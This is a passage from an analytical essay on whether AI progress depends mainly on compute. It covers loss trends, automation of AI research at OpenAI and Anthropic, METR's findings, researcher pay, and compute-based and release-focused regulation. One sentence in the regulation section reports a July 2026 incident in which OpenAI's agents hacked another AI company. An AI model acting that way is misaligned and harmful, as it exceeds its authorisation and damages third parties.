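| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the capability score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly moved. Claude Sonnet's score rose by more than 10 points with no change in loss. The flat loss rules out better pretraining as the cause. These gains came from post-training, mainly reinforcement learning that taught models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time this kind of training spread. Teaching models to reason was an idea, but each company had to use compute on practice attempts to benefit from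 it, so the flat loss doesn't show how much of the gain came from the idea and how much from compute.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Steady growth in effective compute should instead slow the decline, because under a scaling law each further tenfold increase reduces the loss by a smaller amount.

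OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more detailed version. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 with a model code-named Spud. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI then used chips that had accumulated in the meantime to train larger models in quick succession. gw does not claim that this explanation is certain, only that others have to do better.

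The long pause also has a physical explanation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies had run out of chips for much larger training runs. A run with 100 times the compute of GPT-4 would have needed about 800,000 Nvidia H100s for months, when OpenAI had the equivalent of perhaps 500,000 in total. Researchers had also found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. If gw and Transformer are right, ideas about pretraining accumulated for two years but did little to reduce OpenAI's loss, because the company lacked a large, working run to use them in. In that case, ideas and compute acted as complements, and the 2026 figures are a poor guide to how fast either grew that year.

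Measurement may also explain part of the acceleration. thezvi notes that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact in the shape of the curve. thezvi doubts this, but OpenAI's test set is small.

Even a perfectly measured loss would not be enough to calculate an efficiency gain, because nobody knows how low the loss can go. Under the published Chinchilla constants, ten times as much effective compute removes about 30 percent of the avoidable loss, which is the part above that minimum. If the same held for OpenAI's code, the fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would need about six times as much effective compute if the minimum were 0.3, and about 70 times as much if it were 0.6.

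Broader measures of capability did not accelerate in step with the loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that on December 5 METR hypothesized that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which could explain the mismatch. METR published the hypothesis in a note that had gone through less review than its usual reports.

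### Anthropic's training compute

Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that many took far fewer and that outsiders have tended to overestimate the company's training runs (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). The loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.279 in mid-2024, stayed there until early 2025 and dropped to 0.237 with Claude Fable 5.2. An unreleased model from November 2026 reached 0.225.

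These figures are hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the compute-first view, in which the largest training run determines capability. If Anthropic's runs barely grew while its models improved this much, compute's direct share of the improvement was close to zero, well below the 38 to 56 percent in the table above. That share differs between companies. McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, and OpenAI gives compute a larger role in its own explanation.

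Kaplan nevertheless calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. The two statements are consistent because a single training run is a small part of Anthropic's spending. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, the run costs about $175 million. That is about 3 percent of the $5.93 billion that Tom's Hardware gives as Anthropic's minimum spending on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026.

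METR's finding about Anthropic also fits, because it concerns training compute. OpenAI's explanation fits too, because it includes both research and compute. None of the companies has said how much longer its researchers would have taken to find the same algorithms with half as many chips for experiments. That number would show how far algorithmic progress reduces to compute, and the disclosures so far are consistent with almost any answer.

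Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. Many companies could afford such a run. MiniMax spent almost enough on research compute in the first nine months of 2025 to pay for one. MiniMax could not have used that money to buy the series of experiments that Anthropic relied on to decide what to train, although it could learn much of what Anthropic found from a researcher who changed employers or from a detailed publication.

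## Whether researchers follow compute or can be replaced by it

Many researchers want to work where they can run large experiments. If they always moved to the companies with the most compute, a forecaster who knew where the chips were could predict where talent would go. Talent could also reduce to compute if models running on those chips did the researchers' work.

### Hiring at companies with plenty of chips

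Anthropic's staff has grown quickly along with its compute. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, the company grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, or about 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown fourfold a year. At these rates, a tenfold rise in compute spending comes with about five times as many employees. The comparison is loose because the headcount includes sales and support staff. Money from investors and customers paid for both staff and chips, so the two could rise together even if neither attracted the other.

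Some recruits ask for chips. Mark Zuckerberg told The Information in July 2025 that people joining Meta's new AI group wanted as few subordinates and as many graphics chips as possible. But Meta, which had plenty of chips, also had to offer a lot of money. If researchers simply followed compute, it could have hired them at ordinary salaries. In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that Meta was offering OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that only a few senior recruits could expect such sums.

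People also leave companies that have plenty of compute. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. A forecaster who knew only how many chips Anthropic had could not have predicted his resignation.

Share options make it expensive for researchers to leave an AI company. IBTimes UK reports that at the end of June 2026, Anthropic's outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion more than they would cost to exercise. About $48 billion of that was in options that employees could not yet exercise and would normally lose if they left.

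### What high pay shows

High pay could mean good researchers are scarce, or that compute makes each one more productive. In the production function above, both have to be true for pay to rise. Suppose compute grows while the number of researchers stays fixed, and a researcher's pay reflects how much output one more researcher would add. The table shows that added output as a multiple of its starting level, with equal weights on compute and labour.

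| Compute, with labour fixed at 1 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 31.6 | 16.3 |

Ten times as much compute at least doubles a researcher's value at each of these elasticities. If the number of researchers also grew tenfold, each one's value would stay the same. Compute therefore raises the demand for researchers, and their pay rises because their supply grows more slowly than compute.

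Rising pay for researchers does not prove that compute and researchers are strong complements. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, a researcher's value can never exceed four times its starting level, because extra chips soon add almost nothing to what a fixed team can do. If pay kept rising for years as compute grew, an elasticity of 1 or more would fit better.

The formula treats all researchers alike, so it can't explain why a company would offer one person $100 million. A small difference in judgement is worth a lot to a company with a large research budget. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic used at least $5.93 billion of compute for training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026. A researcher whose choices made that compute 1 percent more productive would have been worth about $59 million over those six months. The same person would be worth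 far less to an employer with a hundredth of the compute. High pay for top researchers depends partly on compute, but compute doesn't explain why one person chooses better experiments than another.

Employees' wealth is weaker evidence of a scarcity of researchers than pay offers are. The average exercise price of Anthropic's options was $2.89 a share, and Mint reports an assumed listing price of $74, so much of the gain came from the rise in the company's value after it granted the options. A company that needs to keep someone from joining a rival may also be paying to protect secrets, and that part of the pay is little evidence of how many capable researchers there are.

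### Visas and training

Immigration rules can change the supply of researchers without changing the number of chips. In September 2025 President Trump signed a proclamation that required employers, initially for one year, to pay $100,000 with each new H-1B visa petition for a skilled worker abroad.

A fee like this matters much less to a leading AI company than to a university. Anthropic's prospectus lists $23.7 billion of restricted stock awards that the company still has to record as an expense over an average of about 2.1 years. Spread evenly across 5,300 employees, that is roughly $2 million each per year. For a university hiring a postdoctoral researcher, the fee can exceed a year's salary. The companies that can most easily pay the fee can also afford the most chips, so it could make talent track compute more closely, even though the fee itself is a political decision.

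Training new researchers is too slow to keep up with the growth of compute. A doctorate takes about five years, and compute that grows fourfold a year grows about a thousandfold in that time. Over a few years, a company can add experienced researchers mainly by hiring them from other employers or retraining people from neighbouring fields.

Hiring researchers from rivals doesn't add any to the field as a whole, so at that level it matters more whether models can do their work. A company with the chips can start another copy of a model within minutes.

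### Whitfill and Wu's estimates

Companies with enough AI researchers may still lack the compute to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace research compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

Whitfill and Wu's method relies on changes in relative prices. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, so a company that could easily replace labour with compute should have bought much more compute per employee. They estimated that a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute came with a 2.58 percent rise in compute per employee. This gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

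Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the growing size of frontier models. An experiment close to the size of the best current model takes far more operations than it did in 2016, even though each operation is cheaper. They therefore replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, which is research compute divided by training compute. In this version the elasticity of substitution was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers can't make up for a lack of experiments at all.

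Forecasts depend heavily on which version is used. If AI multiplies research labour by 100 while research compute stays the same, and the two have equal weights, research effort rises about 35-fold at an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 and not at all at an elasticity of zero.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different samples and methods:

| Sample or method | Compute and labour | Near-frontier experiments and labour |
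|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to predict relative prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Calculating compute prices differently reduces the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, which changes the result from substitutes to complements. The results are therefore not qualitatively similar in every case, although Whitfill and Wu describe them that way. At 0.89, a hundredfold increase in labour would raise research effort only about sevenfold. The estimate for 2020 onwards is also too uncertain to rule out a value below 1.

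Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute, which is the greatest weakness of their estimate. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Denain and Wu's later figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final training runs that year. The error would not affect the elasticity if each company's ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

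This assumption makes the near-zero estimate especially hard to trust. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, and training compute appears on both sides of the equation. The calculation would then produce an elasticity near zero, whatever the true value, whenever headcount at a given level of training compute had little relation to wages and chip prices. The same circularity helps explain why the second version fits the data almost perfectly.

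The other data are rough too. Headcounts include product and operations staff, and many wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also had to guess which chips each company used. The company-years they list add up to 25 rather than 27. Training runs grew for many reasons besides cheaper chips, including investors' enthusiasm, so even good price data might not have isolated the effect.

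There is some reason to doubt the larger estimate in particular. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the simpler equation had been right, adding training compute to it should not have changed the result. Gundlach and colleagues found that some ideas help only in large models, which also suggests that the size of experiments matters. But if researchers, or AI models, became better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, they would need less compute for each reliable result. The historical data can't show how quickly that might happen.

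### OpenAI's measurements of its agents

More direct evidence comes from the companies' own use of AI. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its coding agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

Success varied greatly by task. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs but 35 percent when launching them. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives other success rates from the report, including 72 percent for answering technical questions, 29 percent for building environments to train and test models, and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

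These success rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and OpenAI warns that the mix may have changed as models improved. The true improvement was larger than the measured one if researchers began to hand over harder work, and smaller if they learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

Agents that succeed on 46 percent of single tasks are also far from automating a project. If a project consisted of four such tasks, and success on each was independent, agents would finish it unaided only about 4 percent of the time. The same agents could be very useful if a person checked each step and restarted the failures. OpenAI found earlier in the year that more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to intervene at least once.

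Agents already use a lot of compute. The median OpenAI researcher used just over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Over 250 working days, the October rate would come to $600,000, comparable to a generous salary. At the 90th percentile, researchers used $23,000 a day. The real cost to OpenAI is probably lower, but the chips that run these agents can't serve customers or train models at the same time.

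OpenAI also asked staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers were 40 percent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its compute. If output were proportional to headcount, a team willing to lose 40 percent of its people would value the agents as much as a 1.7-fold increase in productivity. If output depended on both people and compute, with constant returns to scale and an elasticity of substitution of 1, the two answers together would imply a gain of about 1.2-fold. These figures are rough because the survey covered 101 employees and a hypothetical trade, but they are far below some of the gains that AI company staff report when asked directly.

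### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic uses a six-level scale developed by Epoch AI to measure how much of its research AI does. The scale runs from level 0, where a person works without AI, to level 5, where AI works alone. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and that at level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

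Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, or between five and six per employee.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index by compiling about 15,000 tasks from a sample of its internal work records, messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorting them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the work, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Models may overrate their own contribution, and a copy of the same model might share that bias.

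Even an accurate index would not measure how much progress depends on Claude. If AI leads a quarter of the work but people still decide whether an experiment is worth running, Anthropic may need those people as much as ever. The steep rise since February is more informative than the level, as long as Anthropic applied the same standards to both months.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the result of this work. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

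The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold acceleration in benchmark scores. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have understated their abilities, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. Progress may also have been unusually slow before the acceleration, making the baseline low.

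METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI would have raised that by two thirds. Tadepalli argues that research compute also grew, which would lower AI's share. METR itself thinks other causes contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Anthropic employees reported much larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those using the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These estimates came from interviews and informal polls, and METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

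Still, a twelvefold gain for individuals could be consistent with a much smaller gain for the company. If AI makes 44 percent of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the work as a whole takes about 60 percent of the original time. The pace then rises by two thirds, as in METR's estimate.

People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR (2026) compared how long experienced open-source developers took on tasks with and without AI. In early 2025, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. In a later study, developers from the original group took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, but the result was statistically consistent with no benefit. METR thinks the true gain could be much higher, because some of the developers and tasks that would have benefited most did not enter the experiment.

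### What Anthropic redacted

METR's full report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. According to METR, Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement in Chan and Huamani's article, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said the details were also commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster.

According to thezvi, METR had access to data on algorithmic efficiency, spending on AI agents, compute for different kinds of training, and headcount. It also saw which employees Anthropic credited with particular advances. These records could show whether progress depends on a few exceptional people, on the number of experiments or on AI, but the public version only summarises the kinds of data METR saw.

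METR found no obvious bottleneck in the year ahead, but it had little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

In August, Anthropic publicly estimated that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2", which turned out to be too cautious. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly have passed two. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Companies also have commercial reasons to exaggerate what their models can do, so their disclosures could be wrong in either direction.

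### Judgement, unclear tasks and experiments

The strongest reason to doubt that compute can replace researchers is that people still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers said they developed ideas in conversation with the coding agent Codex. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), one said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

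Models may be catching up in judgement. Anthropic compared the next step a researcher chose in a research session with the step a model suggested. gentic.news reports that the best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. But choosing the next step is much easier than deciding which problem a team should spend a year on. High-level planning is still a tiny fraction of what OpenAI's agents write.

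Real research also often starts without a clear goal, whereas METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which models can practise and evaluators can score. In a real project, a researcher may have to work out what a colleague wants, notice that a dataset is wrong or realise that the original question was a bad one. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents still struggle to plan experiments, and that work which looks finished can need substantial correction. A faster agent may therefore create more work for the people who check its output.

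Even perfect judgement would not remove the need for experiments. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since records began in January 2025, but their compute had also grown significantly. OpenAI expects compute to become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease. METR's finding of no significant bottleneck suggests this had not yet happened at Anthropic, though Anthropic has far more compute than most developers. At a company with few chips, automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

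### Scarcer before unnecessary

AI can make researchers more valuable before it makes them unnecessary, because when it takes over part of their work, progress depends more on the work they still do. At Anthropic, code review became the constraint once Claude was writing much of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Such a company needs more good reviewers, even though it needs fewer people to write code.

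Tadepalli's model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* can be used to calculate when researchers would become less valuable. It divides research into many tasks, and AI can do a certain share of them. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. In the example below, AI supplies nine times as much labour as the human researchers, and the company assigns people and AI to tasks in the most productive way.

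| Share of tasks AI can do | Research effort | Value of one more researcher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 75% | 8.4 | 3.4 |
| 90% or more | 10 | 1 |

At first, people can focus on the tasks models can't do, and each additional researcher eases the bottleneck. When AI can do half the tasks, a researcher is worth more than three times as much as before. Once it can do 90 percent of them, people and models together have enough labour for every task, and one more researcher adds no more than an equivalent amount of AI labour. Researchers are then as useful as they were before AI, but a company could get the same work by buying more chips.

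High pay and continued hiring are therefore compatible with rapid automation. Anthropic was still expanding its staff in 2026 while Claude wrote 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code. This fits the middle of the table better than the bottom, although much of the hiring was for non-research jobs.

The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and it treats everything AI can't do as work any researcher could do. If only a few people have good research judgement, their value could rise much further while other researchers' value fell. Tadepalli argues that adding more people can't make up for this kind of skill, and that no number of first-year computer-science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

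Over a longer period, chips may be a tighter limit than human skill. In 80 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, progress depended more on how much research each chip could support than on how quickly AI learned to do new tasks. Tadepalli assumes that AI keeps taking over research tasks at a rate based on past trends, so the results would be wrong if the last few tasks, such as choosing what to study, were much harder than the rest.

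Automating research would also shift power within companies. Researchers have some influence over their employers because they can leave. That influence may grow while researchers are scarce and would shrink if models could do all their work.

A company needs more than chips to replace researchers in this way. The Indian Express reports that the models behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased. A rival with the same compute would have had to use weaker models and rely more on people until it developed or gained access to equally good ones.

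## Whether regulation works through compute or apart from it

A company with chips, data and capable models may still need a permit to build a data centre, a licence to copy a newspaper or approval to release a product. If regulation reduces to compute, then knowing how much compute exists and who owns it should be enough to predict which rules governments will adopt and what those rules will achieve. Some rules are based on counts of chips or operations, but others govern data or the release of models, and judges and voters have shaped many of these.

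| Rule or proposal | What it acts on | Legal status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties above 10^25 operations | Training compute | In force since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53, duties above 10^26 operations | Training compute | In force since January 2026 |
| Zoning, environmental and grid rules | Data centres | In force, different in each place |
| US copyright law | Training data | In force, but judges disagree on how it applies to AI |
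| Anthropic's settlement with authors | Past copying of pirated books | Preliminary court approval in September 2025 |
| European Commission's power to restrict or fine | Release | In force since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act and MONITOR Act | Mainly release | Proposed in Congress, not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Release and pace of development | Discussion draft |
| Limits based on pretraining loss | Pretraining | Proposal from OpenAI |

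### Training-compute thresholds

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a safety plan. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives it no power to block a model.

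Neither law limits how much compute a company may use to train a model, but going above a threshold triggers testing and reporting duties. Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can calculate the number of operations before training, while nobody can test what a model does until it exists.

Better algorithms weaken such a trigger. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that took 10^26 operations to train. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, another developer can reach the same capability with 10^25 operations about 1.3 years later (ln 10 / ln 6). If it improves threefold a year, this takes about 2.1 years. The next table extends the calculation and adds the hardware needed for a 30-day run, assuming that each Nvidia H100 runs at 40 percent of its peak.

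| Training compute needed | Time at sixfold gains | Time at threefold gains | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 0 | 0 | 96,000 | 120 megawatts |
| 10^25 operations | 1.3 years | 2.1 years | 9,600 | 12 megawatts |
| 10^24 operations | 2.6 years | 4.2 years | 960 | 1.2 megawatts |

A cluster that draws 120 megawatts is hard to hide, but one that draws 1.2 megawatts fits into an ordinary data centre. To keep covering the same capability, a legislature would have to divide its compute threshold by six every year and regulate many more organisations each time.

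The 10^26 threshold already misses important models, since most Claude models released in 2026 took less compute. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish also blames reliance on this threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents hacked another AI company, outside regulation. Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets only 1.3 years of progress.

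SB 53's compute count also leaves out trials and failed runs, which took most of the chip time for the Olmo 3 models. It includes only the original training run and later changes such as reinforcement learning.

Lawmakers have begun to add other criteria. The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold, for example because it has very many users. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the original FRONTIER Act, which House members introduced in July 2026, would set duties according to what a system can do. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) adds that the bill's audits would depend on a company's revenue and resources. These criteria remain meaningful when algorithms improve, but somebody has to test the models or judge their importance.

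### Permits and grid connections

Permits for data centres limit the supply of compute. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a developer could buy tens of thousands of chips in about six months, but needed one to two years to build a data centre to house them, and two to three years to build a very large one or its power plant. A new chip factory took four to five years to build. On average, each tenfold increase in a company's compute added about a year to the time needed to obtain it.

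Law accounts for only part of these delays. Federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch AI expected politics to make them less of an obstacle. Connecting new power stations to the grid is slow for both legal and technical reasons. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical American power project completed in 2023 had requested its grid connection nearly five years earlier.

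Epoch AI expected these waits to slow the growth of compute. OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year, which would have led to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that cluster to about 2035. The slowdown had not appeared in company accounts by late 2026, when spending on compute was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Some of that growth reflected higher prices rather than more chips.

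Companies can also work around delays. Elon Musk's xAI finished its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days, partly by running gas turbines on site instead of waiting for enough grid power. Residents and environmental groups objected that the turbines lacked permits, and in July 2025 the county approved 15 of them. The rules changed how the data centre got its power but did not stop xAI from training models there.

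### Copyright, licences and crawlers

A copyright judgment can make a dataset illegal without affecting the supply of chips, unlike a delayed permit, which holds up chips. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided in June 2025, Judge William Alsup found that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, which American copyright law permits without the owner's consent. He also found that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, mainly because the plaintiffs had offered little evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books, but he wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

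Other courts have been less favourable to developers. In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware rejected a fair-use defence by Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal notes to build a competing search tool that did not generate text. An appeals court agreed to review the decision. In November 2025 a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models had unlawfully memorised song lyrics, a ruling OpenAI could appeal.

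Anthropic settled the part of *Bartz* about pirated books for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. That would pay for more than eight training runs of 10^26 operations at $175 million each. But the settlement covers past copying and sets no precedent. By the time of the ruling, Anthropic had already found a legal alternative, which was to buy printed books, cut off their bindings and scan the pages. The law therefore changed how the company got its books and raised the price, but left it free to train on them.

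Licences are cheaper. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI's contract with the publisher News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's technology. Through those credits, OpenAI was exchanging inference compute for data. The contract's total value would be about $50 million a year, or roughly 0.15% of the $34 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent in 2025. A rich developer can afford many such contracts, so the need for licences hurts smaller competitors more.

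Website owners can also refuse to let AI developers collect their text. Longpre and colleagues (2024) found in *Consent in Crisis* that within a year, owners had used robots.txt files to close off about 5 percent of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. Among its most important and actively maintained sources, the share was 28 percent. Since July 2025 the internet company Cloudflare, which serves about a fifth of all websites, has blocked AI crawlers by default on new sites. A robots.txt file is a request, and its legal force in the United States is uncertain. In the European Union, owners can exclude their pages from commercial text mining by reserving their rights in a machine-readable form, and the AI Act requires developers to have a policy for respecting those reservations.

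Compute can make up for some of the lost text. If refusals removed a fifth of a developer's text, the developer could repeat a quarter of what remained. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, the model would then learn almost as much as before, losing only 0.2 percent of its effective data. This assumes that the missing text resembles the rest, which it often doesn't, because the owners who refuse include newspapers that report events nobody else has written about. The effect of a data rule therefore depends partly on compute, but the owner of the text decides whether to license it.

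### Rules on release

In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and restrict or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so these powers control release much more than development.

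The United States had no comparable federal law in December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, much as the Trump administration already does in practice. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations to test models, whereas the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and have them test models before internal use as well.

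The SAFE AI Act would regulate the development of AI models as well as their release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, could make companies set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development. It could also require a minimum level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research. A regulator with these powers could slow development without taking any chips out of use.

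Most of the draft's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations when the law passes would need about 7 × 10^24 by then, less than the EU's threshold. A power to limit capabilities would still cover a model with that capability, but a training compute limit that Congress had fixed at the outset might not.

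Delaying a release doesn't necessarily delay development. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that limits on compute or automated research slow the growth of capabilities, but longer safety testing before release does not. The developer can keep using the model internally during the delay, which matters more as models do more of the research. The delay may instead slow competitors that learn from released models.

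Limits on compute may also slow progress less than their size suggests. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 24-fold. Halving the largest training run would then set a developer back by ln 2 / ln 24 years, or about two and a half months. Halving research compute as well would slow the search for better algorithms, by about 27 percent under Tadepalli's formula, and the delay would keep growing. A cap on training runs alone is therefore much weaker than a cap on all the compute a company uses for research.

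### Proposals to pace development

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower growth in AI capabilities. WLRN reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed. OpenAI has also asked for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

Amodei followed this on November 30 with proposals for a federal law. Developers would assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of a dangerous one. Outside assessors would work at companies with the same access as employees.

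Another proposal is to delay the use of new models in AI research. According to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, and Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. The delay removes no chips, but it interrupts the cycle of using each model to build a better one. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point on the capability index makes engineers 9 percent more productive, so a model four points better would make them about 40 percent more productive. Under Amodei's rule, a company would go without that gain for two to three months after each such model, while continuing to use the previous one.

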